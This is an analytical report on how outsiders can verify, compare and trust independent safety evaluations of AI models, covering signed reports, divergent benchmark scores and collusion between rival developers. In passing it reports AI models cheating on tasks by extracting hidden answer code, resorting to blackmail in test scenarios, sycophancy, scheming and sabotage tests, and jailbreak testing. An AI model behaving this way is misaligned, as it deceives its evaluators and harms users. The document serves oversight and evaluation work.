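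A recent investigation shows that omissions can be subtler than a missing report. Two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated how agents running on OpenAI's models came to attack the company Hugging Face. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from their report, and the two organisations changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stated that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But they also acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced their drafting and redactions.

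An expected set can't detect such changes, because the report exists and arrived under its authors' names. For M, C could take three precautions if its contract with A allows them:

- The test plan lists the questions that C's report must answer, so that a missing answer is as visible as a missing report.
- C marks every redaction in the report and states who asked for it.
- C registers a digest of its findings before A sees the draft.

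Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, use the last of these techniques to stop AI models that act as judges from changing a score once the answer's author is revealed. The judge publishes a digest of its score joined to a secret random value before it is told which model wrote the answer. Afterwards it reveals the score and the random value, and anyone can check them against the digest. If C published such a digest and never revealed the contents, everyone would know that C had committed to something on that date and withheld it. A test that C never ran would produce no digest, so C's deadline would still have to be on a list.

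More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter in which evaluators ask for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. Missing reports would be easier to detect if every contract also let the evaluator disclose that it has agreed to test a model, and later that it has stopped.

### Which duties could define an expected set?

A law or agreement can supply an expected set of reports if outsiders can work out from its text which ones should exist, who should write them and when they are due.

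The White House Accord on Super Intelligence doesn't give outsiders a way to tell that a report is missing. President Trump and leading AI executives signed the one-page document in late September 2026. As Reuters reported, independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but the accord doesn't specify how anyone should conduct it. An outsider can conclude that each company that signed should arrange some evaluation, but can't name a report that should exist by a particular date in 2027. The accord is also voluntary, so a company that arranged no evaluation would be breaking a promise but not the law.

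The Trump administration has a separate framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models. It told a few technology companies that it would not publish the framework, according to people who spoke to Semafor. Even if the framework precisely lists the reviews, outsiders can't compare that list with the reviews that took place. Some in the industry worried that companies that weren't briefed might not volunteer because they know too little about the framework.

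A legal duty to undergo audits, of the kind associated with Illinois's SB 315, is a better basis for an expected set than a voluntary promise. How much better depends on whether the law specifies which developers need an audit, how often, who may carry it out, and whether the public can see the report or at least a notice that it exists. California's register of auditors will specify only who may carry out certain audits. An audit duty may apply to a company instead of a model. A yearly audit of A would then add one report a year to the expected set, but that report could be present and favourable even if no outsider had ever tested M.

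Whether a report is missing depends on which models the rule covers and when the report is due. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the safety report that developers usually publish with a new model. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a "frontier" model and didn't require one, according to Fortune's *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*. If a rule covers only frontier models and the developer decides which models those are, no report was missing. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. That card would have been missing for weeks under a rule that required it on the day of release, but never missing under a rule with no deadline.

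A duty is harder for a developer to escape if it begins with an event that outsiders can observe, such as a model going on sale. For M, the rule might require two outside reports within 60 days of the first sale. A could not avoid the rule by calling M a minor update, and anyone who knew the date of the first sale could work out when the reports were due.

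## When do two reports about one model contradict each other?

A customer who searches the log in June finds two outside reports on M. C reports 12% unsafe answers and B reports 21% (both figures are invented for this example). The customer could tell from the signatures whether the reports contradict each other only if the same party had signed both figures. Since different parties signed them, the customer has to find out whether B and C measured the same thing.

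### When one issuer signs two versions

Suppose A sends customers a signed report of unsafe answers in 20 of 200 runs, and sends a regulator a signed report of 34 in 200. Both reports are about M, and both are number 3 in A's series of attestations. This is equivocation, because A has shown conflicting signed statements to different audiences. Anyone who has both reports can prove it with three checks:

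1. Both signatures verify with A's public key.
2. Both attestations have the same issuer, subject and number.
3. Their digests differ.

If issuer A signs two attestations with the same number but different figures, anyone can detect the conflict without understanding the test or knowing which figure is right, because A should have signed only one attestation with that number. Two different signed roots for logs of the same size expose a log operator's split view in the same way.

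The proof depends on the number, or on some other identifier for that set of runs. Without one, A can reply that it ran the test twice and got 20, then 34. Both statements could then be true, though A would still have to explain why each reader received only one of them. To correct a mistake honestly, A should issue a report with a new number and the digest of the report it replaces, so that nobody takes it for a second version of the original.

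The two reports also have to reach the same person, which a shared log makes much more likely.

None of this helps with B and C. Each signed one figure, and neither promised to agree with the other. Their figures could differ because of chance, differences in what they tested or how they tested it, an honest mistake, or deliberate bias.

### Which details have to match?

A customer can compare two results properly only if both reports record the same eight details:

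| Field | Example of a difference that could change the result |
|---|---|
| Subject | A replaced the model's weights between the two tests |
| Test version | The test's maintainers removed or rewrote some tasks |
| Test software | One program lets the model keep its earlier reasoning and the other doesn't |
| Prompts and settings | One tester allowed longer answers |
| Safeguards | One tester's prompts went through a stricter filter |
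| Level of access | One tester could fine-tune the model |
| Number of runs | One tester did 200 runs and the other 20 |
| Scoring rule | One tester counted refusals as safe answers and the other left them out |

Two reports about one model can differ without either being at fault. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, separates how testers score answers from how they obtain them in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Testers should always use the same scoring criteria and graders, but whether they should also use the same prompts depends on their goal. A tester who wants to know the most that a model can do may have to adapt the prompts to it, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about the model's abilities. The guide recommends that testers who refine their prompts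 record each change, the reason for it and its effect. With these records, a reader can see whether one tester put more effort into the prompts than the other.

Access matters most when one tester finds a dangerous ability and another doesn't. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access. At the first, evaluators can only send prompts and read the answers, and get little information about the model. At the second, they also get a limited view of the model's internal workings and much more information about it. At the third, they have full access and can fine-tune the model. Charnock and colleagues warn that the safeguards on a released model can hide what it can do.

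Suppose C has first-level access and finds no sign that M can help with a cyberattack, while D has third-level access and finds that it can. These reports are compatible, since D may have found an ability that C could not reach. The time allowed for testing also matters. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

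A report needs separate fields for access and safeguards. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final model and a "railfree" version, which apparently had fewer safeguards, through the same kind of interface. A report that recorded only the interface would not show which version produced the result.

### Could chance explain 24 and 42?

Even if M's true rate of unsafe answers was the same in both tests, B and C would probably not have counted exactly the same number. A two-proportion test compares the gap between them with the gap that luck alone would typically produce:

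1. The two rates are 24/200 = 0.12 and 42/200 = 0.21, so the gap is 0.09.
2. If there is no real difference, the best estimate of the shared rate is p = (24 + 42)/400 = 0.165.
3. The standard error of the gap is √(p(1 − p)(1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.037.
4. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives z = 0.09/0.037 ≈ 2.4.

If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur only about 1.5% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The size of the real difference is uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 16 percentage points. For A's 20 and C's 24, z is only about 0.6. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time, so the gap needs no other explanation.

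A customer who compares many reports will get some false alarms. Ten issuers make 45 pairs. Even if all ten measured the same underlying rate, a customer who flags every gap that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time will flag about two pairs on average. A common remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of pairs. With three reports on M, the limit becomes about 1.7%, and the probability of the gap between B and C falls just below it.

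The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If B had used 20 prompts ten times each, its 200 answers would contain less information than answers to 200 different prompts, and z would be too high. In the example, B and C each used the same 200 prompts once, which allows a more sensitive comparison if they publish the result for each prompt. Suppose 22 prompts led to unsafe answers in both tests, 20 only in B's and 2 only in C's. The tests then differ on 20 + 2 = 22 prompts. Chance alone would tend to split these evenly, and a split of 20 to 2 gives z = (20 − 2)/√22 ≈ 3.8. The customer could also read the 20 prompts that led to unsafe answers only in B's test to see what they have in common.

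### B tested a different filter

The customer now compares the other details. B and C used the same test, software, prompts and scoring rule, and both went through A's public interface. According to A, the weights were the same too. The only difference is the output filter, which A relaxed on 3 May. C tested M before that date, behind version 5 of the filter, while B tested it from 5 to 12 May, behind version 6. The reports therefore don't contradict each other, because both figures can be right.

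The customer still doesn't know whether the filter caused the gap. C could repeat the test with version 6 of the filter. If C then found about 42 unsafe answers, the filter would be the likely cause, but if C found about 24 again, B and C would have a real disagreement. A quicker check is to run version 5 on the 42 unsafe answers that B recorded. If that version blocks about 20 of them, it accounts for most of the gap.

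Only A reports the filter's version, so it could invent a change to explain away B's result. But if A registered its notice of the change before B's report appeared on 15 May, it can't have invented the change in response to that report.

B's figure of 21% is more useful to the customer because it describes the product they will get, M with version 6. The reports from A and C, which A's sales department sent, both describe a filter that A no longer uses.

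The weights alone don't always identify what somebody tested. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, according to R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026). With Anthropic's test software, Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, and Mythos 5 scored 88.0%. If two reports of these scores listed only the digest of the weights as their subject, they would look like conflicting results for one model.

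### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Test software can make a much larger difference than B's filter did. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The test consists of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the model has to work out.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores from two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness gives every developer's models the same minimal interface, and the model must choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the developer designed for its own model. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

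ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning Astra did:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's two published scores, 62.7% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, differ in two fields, harness and reasoning effort. The gap is still about 36 points when both harnesses use maximum effort, so the harness accounts for nearly all of it. Reasoning effort makes a large difference in the Standard harness and hardly any in the other, so a reader can't adjust for it by adding a fixed number of points.

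If ARC Prize had signed both scores without naming the harness, software would have found two different scores from one issuer for the same model and test, and might have reported equivocation. ARC Prize avoids this by reporting the two kinds of result separately and labelling each with its harness.

Labels help only if people repeat them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the comparison without mentioning the harness. Two months earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reported that Sol did far better when it could keep its reasoning and condense long conversations. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard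 got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

ARC Prize regards the Standard harness as the fair way to compare developers' models, and the Provider Adapter as a measure of how well a model does with its developer's own tools. A customer who will use Astra through those tools may reasonably care more about the Provider Adapter result.

### METR's three time horizons for Sol

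Two results can differ greatly even if they come from the same runs. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

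METR calculated the result under three scoring rules:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement. The middle figure is especially uncertain because leaving out the cheating left no data for several of the long tasks. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so other fields matter besides the scoring rule.

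METR published all three of these figures and explained the rules, so readers can choose between them. If three organisations had each published one figure, readers would probably have thought the organisations seriously disagreed about Sol. More runs would not have resolved the dispute, because it would have been about what counts as success.

B and C can do something similar by publishing the number of runs with each outcome instead of only a total. Suppose ten of C's runs crashed and C counted them as safe. A reader who wants to exclude them can calculate 24 of 190, or 12.6%, but only if C listed the crashes separately.

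### Small gaps on Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench, the coding test on which Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differed, gives models tasks to complete through a computer's command line. A separate program, called an agent, passes the model's commands to the computer. On the Terminal-Bench leaderboard for version 2.1, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% with OpenAI's agent, Codex CLI, but 78.2% with Terminus 2, the benchmark's own agent. OpenAI's published figure, as R&D World reports it, was 88.0%. These three scores for one model on one version of the test span almost ten points.

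Two scores for the same model can differ by chance alone. Fable 5 scored 83.1% (±2.0 points) with Anthropic's agent and 80.4% (±2.3 points) with Terminus 2, a difference that chance could easily account for.

Version 4.0 has only 66 tasks, so each is worth about 1.5 percentage points. Suppose a rival developer reports 57.9% for a model and an independent tester reports 60%, a gap of about 1.4 tasks. Neither score is a whole number of tasks, so both must be averages over repeated attempts. With one attempt at each task, the standard error of each score could be up to six points. Repeated attempts reduce it, so the customer needs to know how many there were before treating the gap as a disagreement.

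The benchmark version number has to be exact. Terminal-Bench 4.0 dropped eight of the 74 tasks in version 3.0 and revised 20, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* reports that version 4.1 has the same 66 tasks but updated verifiers, the programs that check whether a model has completed a task. A model could therefore get different scores on 4.0 and 4.1 for identical work.

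### How often do published results diverge?

Reuel and colleagues gathered published test results for 5,816 models and searched them for diverging scores. Their system combines a community archive of test results, automatically generated descriptions of benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), and catalogues of models. In June 2026 it held about 102,000 results from 30 organisations on 635 benchmarks.

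For 98.2% of the 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so even a badly wrong result had no other report to contradict it.

The study compares scores that different organisations reported for the same model on the same benchmark and metric. It flags a divergence if the gap between the highest and lowest scores is more than 5% of the range of possible scores, or five points on a percentage scale. Of 181 groups of scores, 94 (51.9%) exceeded this threshold.

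The study found divergence in only 7.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark with more than one reporting party, so the 51.9% figure doesn't mean that half of all double-checked results conflict. That figure must describe a narrower selection, because its 181 groups can't include every result that several organisations reported. On MMLU-Pro alone, 166 models had results from at least two organisations, and only six entries diverged. If all 166 were among the 181 groups, at most 21 groups could have diverged, not 94.

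The definition of "party" also varies. The study's formula groups reporters by their relationship to the developer, so B and C, both outsiders, would count as one party and their nine-point gap would not be flagged as a divergence between parties. The 51.9% figure is based on treating each organisation as a party, so the gap would be flagged.

The threshold ignores chance. If two testers each did 200 runs on a model with a true rate of 12%, their results would differ by more than five points about one time in ten through luck alone. With 20,000 runs each, results of 12% and 14% would be almost impossible to explain by luck, but the study would not flag them. The threshold is also too coarse for rare failures. Unsafe answers in 1 of 200 runs and in 8 of 200 differ by a factor of eight, but by only 3.5 points.

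Some divergences are probably matching errors. Reuel and colleagues checked samples of their software's decisions and found that it had identified 98.3% of models correctly but only 77.4% of benchmarks. One of their examples of divergence is Llama 3.2, which scored 20.9% on MMLU-Pro according to Hugging Face and 61.8% according to Arcadia Impact. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

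Even when two reports really do diverge, readers can seldom work out why. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For the 180 combinations of model and benchmark where both the developer and an outsider had reported results, outsiders reported 16.6% of these settings on average and developers reported none.

The collection contains only results that people contributed or the software gathered, and it overrepresents English-language benchmarks and leading models. The study doesn't establish which of two diverging scores is right, or whether anyone misreported a result.

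### What software can flag and what people must judge

With the eight fields in a fixed format, a customer's software could sort any two reports on M:

1. It verifies both signatures and checks that the subjects match.
2. If one issuer signed two different attestations with the same number, it reports equivocation and keeps both as proof.
3. If a field is missing from either report, it marks the pair as impossible to compare and names the field.
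4. If a field differs, it marks the pair as tested under different conditions and lists the differences.
5. If the conditions match, it runs a statistical test that allows for the number of runs and the number of pairs.
6. If chance is an unlikely explanation, it reports an unexplained disagreement.

For B and C, the software would stop at step 4 and point to the output filter. It should still show the nine-point gap, because a customer who sees only "different conditions" may not look any further.

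A person then has to judge whether the filter could plausibly have had such a large effect, whether to believe A about which version was running, and which conditions are closest to the customer's use of M. Software can detect that two scoring rules differ, but a person has to decide whether a model that found the answer in hidden code has passed the test.

Step 4 also gives issuers a way to avoid comparison. If A changes one minor setting in every test, its test conditions will never match anyone else's, and the software will never report an unexplained disagreement involving A. The test plan should fix all eight fields in advance, and the software should list each issuer's departures from the plan. If A departs from the plan every time and B and C don't, a customer can ask A why.

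## What changes when the issuers are competing developers?

B sells models that compete with M. It probably understands how such models fail better than most outsiders do, but it also gains if customers think badly of M. In 2025 two real competitors, Anthropic and OpenAI, tested each other's models and published the results.

### The 2025 exercise

Anthropic and OpenAI published their results in parallel posts on 27 August 2025. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) gives Anthropic's results, and OpenAI (2025) gives its own.

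| | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Own models, for comparison | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini |
| Access | Public developer interface, with some outside filters relaxed | The same |
| Main subjects | Help with misuse, sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation, hidden sabotage | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, false statements, scheming |

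Anthropic's most labour-intensive test used a version of Claude as an auditor. The auditor invented users, documents and tools, and led each model through long conversations to see whether the model would help with harmful requests or encourage delusions. Claude also scored the conversations, usually without seeing which model had taken part. The misuse scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns.

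o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests, such as recipes for improvised bombs. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user too much. In a separate set of scenarios, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%, but Anthropic had modified the scenarios for these two models, so their rates can't be compared with the others'.

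OpenAI reported some strong results for Claude. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores on a test in which users try to extract a secret password. Claude also did slightly better than o3 when a user's requests conflicted with the system's instructions. It did worse than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On factual questions without web access, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, so they rarely made false statements, while o3 gave more correct answers and also more false ones. OpenAI also ran 100 trials of each of 13 scenarios that tempt a model to deceive, and found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

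Both companies warned readers against exact comparisons. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude, and wrote tool calls into the conversation text instead of using OpenAI's tool-calling mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of transcripts, and Anthropic blamed these errors almost entirely on its software. Anthropic also couldn't run any test that requires a model's private reasoning, whereas OpenAI could read and quote Claude's. OpenAI found that its automatic grader often misclassified nuanced refusals as failures, and did so more often with Claude. After checking many of these cases by hand, OpenAI concluded that grading errors accounted for most of Claude's apparent deficit on one jailbreak test.

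The two reports also seem to conflict about refusals, but both can be right because the developers counted different kinds. Anthropic counted refusals of harmless requests in high-stakes scenarios, and found that o3 refused inappropriately more often than any other model, in about 4% of transcripts, against less than 1% for Sonnet 4. OpenAI counted refusals to answer factual questions, and described Claude as the model family that refuses too much. Software that compared two fields labelled "refusal rate" would wrongly report a contradiction.

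### Were the two reports linked?

The posts from OpenAI and Anthropic were linked only loosely. They appear to have no cryptographic signatures and no digests of the models, which both companies identified by product name. OpenAI's post advises people to read both and has an ordinary web link to Anthropic's, but the link wouldn't reveal whether Anthropic's post was later edited.

Signatures would have added little, since each company published on its own website and nobody disputes who wrote what. The lack of a common test matters more. Both reports cover the same six models, but each company ran only its own tests, so readers can't use a figure in one report to confirm or refute a figure in the other. At most, they can see that the findings agree in direction. For example, both companies found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 weaker than o3 at resisting harmful requests.

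The companies swapped results before publication to reduce the risk of major misunderstandings. This let each correct the other's mistakes, but it also let each ask for gentler wording, and outsiders can't tell whether either company asked. If each had registered a digest of its draft before the swap and released the draft afterwards, anyone could have compared the draft with the published text. Each company also chose which of its tests to run. Without a list fixed in advance, outsiders can't tell whether either company ran a test and left out the result.

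Readers who see only half of such an exercise can easily misunderstand it. The iAfrica.com news report *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests* stated that the project had not directly studied sycophancy, although Anthropic's half includes sycophancy scores.

By September 2026 the two companies were negotiating a more formal exchange. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the agreement would be legally binding and would give each company access to the other's commercial models for stress tests. The companies had not completed the agreement by 22 September, and its terms could still change.

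Under one of the reported terms, neither company would keep the data it collected from the other's models, which would make the results harder to verify. This protects each company from a rival that might use the answers to train its own models, but a tester without the transcripts can't prove its figures if the other company disputes them. Before deleting the transcripts, the tester could register a digest of them and give a copy to a neutral party. A court or an evaluator could then open that copy in a dispute and use the digest to check that nobody had changed it.

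### When does a false report pay?

Suppose B is considering a false report about M. Let G be what B gains from it, q the probability that somebody exposes it, and L what B then loses in customers, reputation and penalties. On average, B ends up with

G − qL

so the false report pays unless qL exceeds G. If G is 10 and L is 40, in any unit of money, B needs a risk of exposure above 25% to be deterred. (All the figures in this model are invented.)

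If B's false report is harsh, A has a strong incentive to check it. A knows its own model, can rerun the test and can publicise any error. Suppose A would expose the report with probability 80% and C, working independently, with probability 20%. Both fail to expose it with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the probability of exposure, q, is 84%.

Suppose A and B each agree to report fewer unsafe answers than they find in the other's model. Neither will expose the other, because each benefits from the other's report and has written a false one itself, so only C is left to check their reports.

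| B's false report | Who might expose it | q | B's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | A and C | 84% | 10 − 33.6 = −23.6 |
| Lenient, by agreement with A | C | 20% | 10 − 8 = +2 |
| Lenient, with three independent checkers | C and two others like it | 49% | 10 − 19.5 = −9.5 |

Collusion therefore lowers q by removing the checker with the best information and the strongest motive. Adding two independent checkers makes the lenient report unprofitable again, even though neither is better than C.

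A heavy fine would raise L, but it would also deter honest issuers. Suppose B has a true but harsh report, would gain 5 by publishing it, and faces a 5% risk that people wrongly discredit it. If L is 40, B's expected loss is 2, so B publishes. If L is 400, the expected loss is 20, so B doesn't publish. Better checking doesn't deter honest issuers, as long as the checkers are accurate.

### Harsh reports on a rival

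The best remedy for an unfairly harsh report is for someone other than A or B to repeat the test. If B had invented its 42 unsafe answers, a neutral tester using the same prompts and settings on the same version of M would probably find far fewer.

A re-run catches only large exaggerations. If the true count were 24 of 200 and B reported 30, chance could easily explain the gap, so q would be close to zero. A developer that wanted to harm a rival would probably do better to exaggerate slightly than to make up a serious failure. B should therefore publish the answers as well as the total, so that others can regrade them. If A's service signs its answers, B can't invent any and would have to cheat in grading them or choosing the prompts. A re-run also requires A to keep the tested version available. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when the 2025 reports came out, and later versions can differ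 from the one a rival criticised.

A also needs a way to answer B's report. A can sign a reply that has the report's digest as its subject and register the reply in the log, where a search for the report would also find it. The reply should identify the figure A disputes and give A's evidence.

Developers already reply informally to assessments of their models. On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish answered on X the same day. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and he defended Anthropic's heavy redactions of the report while accepting that they made METR's work harder to check. That concession made his reply useful. But readers who find METR's report elsewhere may never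 see his post, and a signed link between the two would solve that.

Giving A a right of reply doesn't settle whose account is correct, because A can answer every bad report with a confident denial. A customer who sees a claim beside a denial may ignore both. A's reply should count for little until someone repeats the test.

### Mutual leniency and silence

Mutual leniency is harder to detect than a harsh report because the false reports agree with each other. If A, B and every other developer report about 5% unsafe answers for each other's models, all the signatures verify, no reports are missing and software finds no conflict. The simplest arrangement is for A and B not to test each other's models, or to test them and not publish the results. A list of expected reports would show that reports were missing, but B can account for its missing report with a signed note that it lacked the staff.

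The best protection is to stop developers from choosing who tests them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that companies pay for their evaluations without choosing the evaluator. This also works when the evaluators are rival developers. If six developers each get a tester drawn at random from the other five, each developer has a one in five chance of being assigned to test its own tester. The organiser can reduce this chance to zero by arranging the six in a random circle where each tests the next.

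However, the same six companies will meet again in the next round, and they could all decide to be lenient with everyone. Random assignment makes a deal between two companies difficult but does little to prevent industry-wide leniency, so some of the testers have to come from outside the industry. A public body could rerun a random tenth of the rivals' tests and publish the average difference between its results and theirs. A few reruns of each report might show nothing, but if rivals' results were consistently two points more favourable, the pattern would be clear over many reports.

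Competition authorities face a similar problem with price-fixing, where only the participants know about the agreement. Many offer immunity to the first participant to confess. A regulator of AI testing could do the same, and A would then worry that B would confess first.

In September 2026, Elon Musk suggested that laboratories in the US and China could review each other's models (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). Such rivals would probably find it harder to collude than two companies in San Francisco, but they would also have more reason to exaggerate. Some observers thought the plan unlikely because the competition is fierce.

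### Retaliation and control of access

A can punish B for a harsh report by cutting off its access, suing it, or publishing an equally harsh report on B's model. Shortly after the 2025 tests, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude, according to the iAfrica.com report. Anthropic alleged that OpenAI had used Claude data for competitive purposes, in breach of the terms of service. That account contains no evidence that Anthropic was reacting to OpenAI's findings, and researchers at both companies still wanted more joint testing. But a company can easily end a rival's access, and outsiders may be unable to tell a real breach of contract from a pretext.

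Independent researchers have the same problem. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews earlier work finding that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or receiving legal threats. One proposed remedy is a safe harbour, a promise not to punish testers who act in good faith. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes safe harbours that protect evaluators only if they follow agreed methods and stay within the authorised scope. These conditions are a reasonable way to limit abuse, but the developer may also demand notice and a review before publication. If the terms are too strict, they can delay a warning or discourage the evaluator from giving one.

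For a pair of rivals, the order of publication also matters. If A reads a harsh report from B before finishing its own on B's model, A may decide to be harsher. To prevent this, each company can register a digest of its finished report before either reads the other's. A can still retaliate in the next round or cancel B's access, so the companies should agree in advance on how long access will last and who decides whether the terms have been broken.

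Even a company that never retaliates can weaken a test by allowing too little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give the non-profit SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1, the standard SecureBio follows, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and disclosed all this. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release.

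A tester can avoid asking for permission by testing a model that anybody can download, as METR sometimes does. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels 12 of its 15 listed model evaluations "Partnership" and the other three "No company involvement". Those three covered downloadable models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Every listed report on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic was a partnership. A tester can also use a paid account to test a closed model after release, but only with its normal filters on, and a rival's account may violate the terms of service. Testing before release will probably require a legal right of access, because the developer has no other reason to accept a tester it dislikes.

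### Tests that favour their author's models

In the 2025 exercise, the developers' tests had two opposing biases, so they did not simply make each developer's own models look good.

Testing software tends to help the models it was built for. Anthropic's software was unfamiliar to OpenAI's models, and its sabotage test didn't preserve their hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. OpenAI's models looked safer because they succeeded at hidden sabotage much less often than the Claude models, but Anthropic thought that most of this difference reflected how well each model could work with the software.

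The choice of questions often has the opposite effect. A developer looks for prompts that make its current models fail, and keeps those. OpenAI developed almost all its scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models. Its testers found the prompts for conflicting instructions by attacking particular models, then ran the same prompts on the others. A model that wasn't the original target may do well just because nobody has searched for its weaknesses, as OpenAI acknowledged. Claude's good result on conflicting instructions is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

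A and B should instead agree on common tests before they start. Each can contribute half of the prompts, and both should run all of them on both models with both companies' software. The customer can then see whether M does badly only with B's software. If M does badly only on B's prompts, B may have looked harder for M's weaknesses. In that case, the poor results are a real finding about M but an unfair basis for ranking the two models.

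Developers start to target common tests once they know them. Keeping the questions secret helps, but not always. When Dave and colleagues replaced public tests with private ones in a simulated market, the gap between a model's score and its users' satisfaction shrank on 10 of 13 tests and grew on three. The gap grew where the private version happened to reward abilities that developers had already concentrated on. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions, and the researchers don't know whether any real test behaves this way. A and B would still have to check that the secret questions match the published description of what the test measures.

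### What may competitors agree to publish?

Most of these remedies require rivals to cooperate, and competition law limits that cooperation. In the US, the Sherman Act prohibits companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Many other countries have similar laws. Two US Supreme Court decisions show risks on both sides.

In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the court upheld a finding that a group of dentists had acted unlawfully by agreeing not to send X-rays to insurers, who wanted them so they could check whether treatments were necessary. An agreement between A and B to withhold bad test results from customers would look uncomfortably similar.

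*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned an unfairly harsh safety opinion. A vice-president of the leading maker of a boiler safety device also sat on the society's boiler standards committee. He helped draft an inquiry to the society, whose reply cast doubt on the safety of a new competitor's device. His company's salespeople then used the reply against the competitor. The court held the society liable.

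A and B would therefore be safer if they coordinated their methods but not their findings. They could settle the prompts, format and publication date before anyone knows the results, and each could then publish its findings without the other's approval. They should not discuss prices, release dates or which failures to mention. They could also ask the US Department of Justice whether it would challenge the plan, although its answer wouldn't stop private parties from suing.

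A neutral organiser reduces the risk further, but the Hydrolevel case shows that being neutral in name isn't enough. The organiser has to keep A's and B's employees away from decisions about each other's models. Some companies will probably still decline out of caution, and some may use the law as an excuse not to take part.

### Why reports against interest carry more weight

If B reports that M is safe, the report helps B's competitor. A customer should usually give it more weight than the same report from A, because B has little reason to make it up.

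Suppose a customer starts out thinking that M is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. What a favourable report is worth depends on how often the issuer would give one in each case (all figures invented):

| Who reports that M is safe | Chance of this report if M is safe | Chance if M is unsafe | Customer's estimate that M is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 61% |
| B, as a real competitor | 70% | 5% | 93% |
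| B, after a deal with A | 95% | 90% | 51% |

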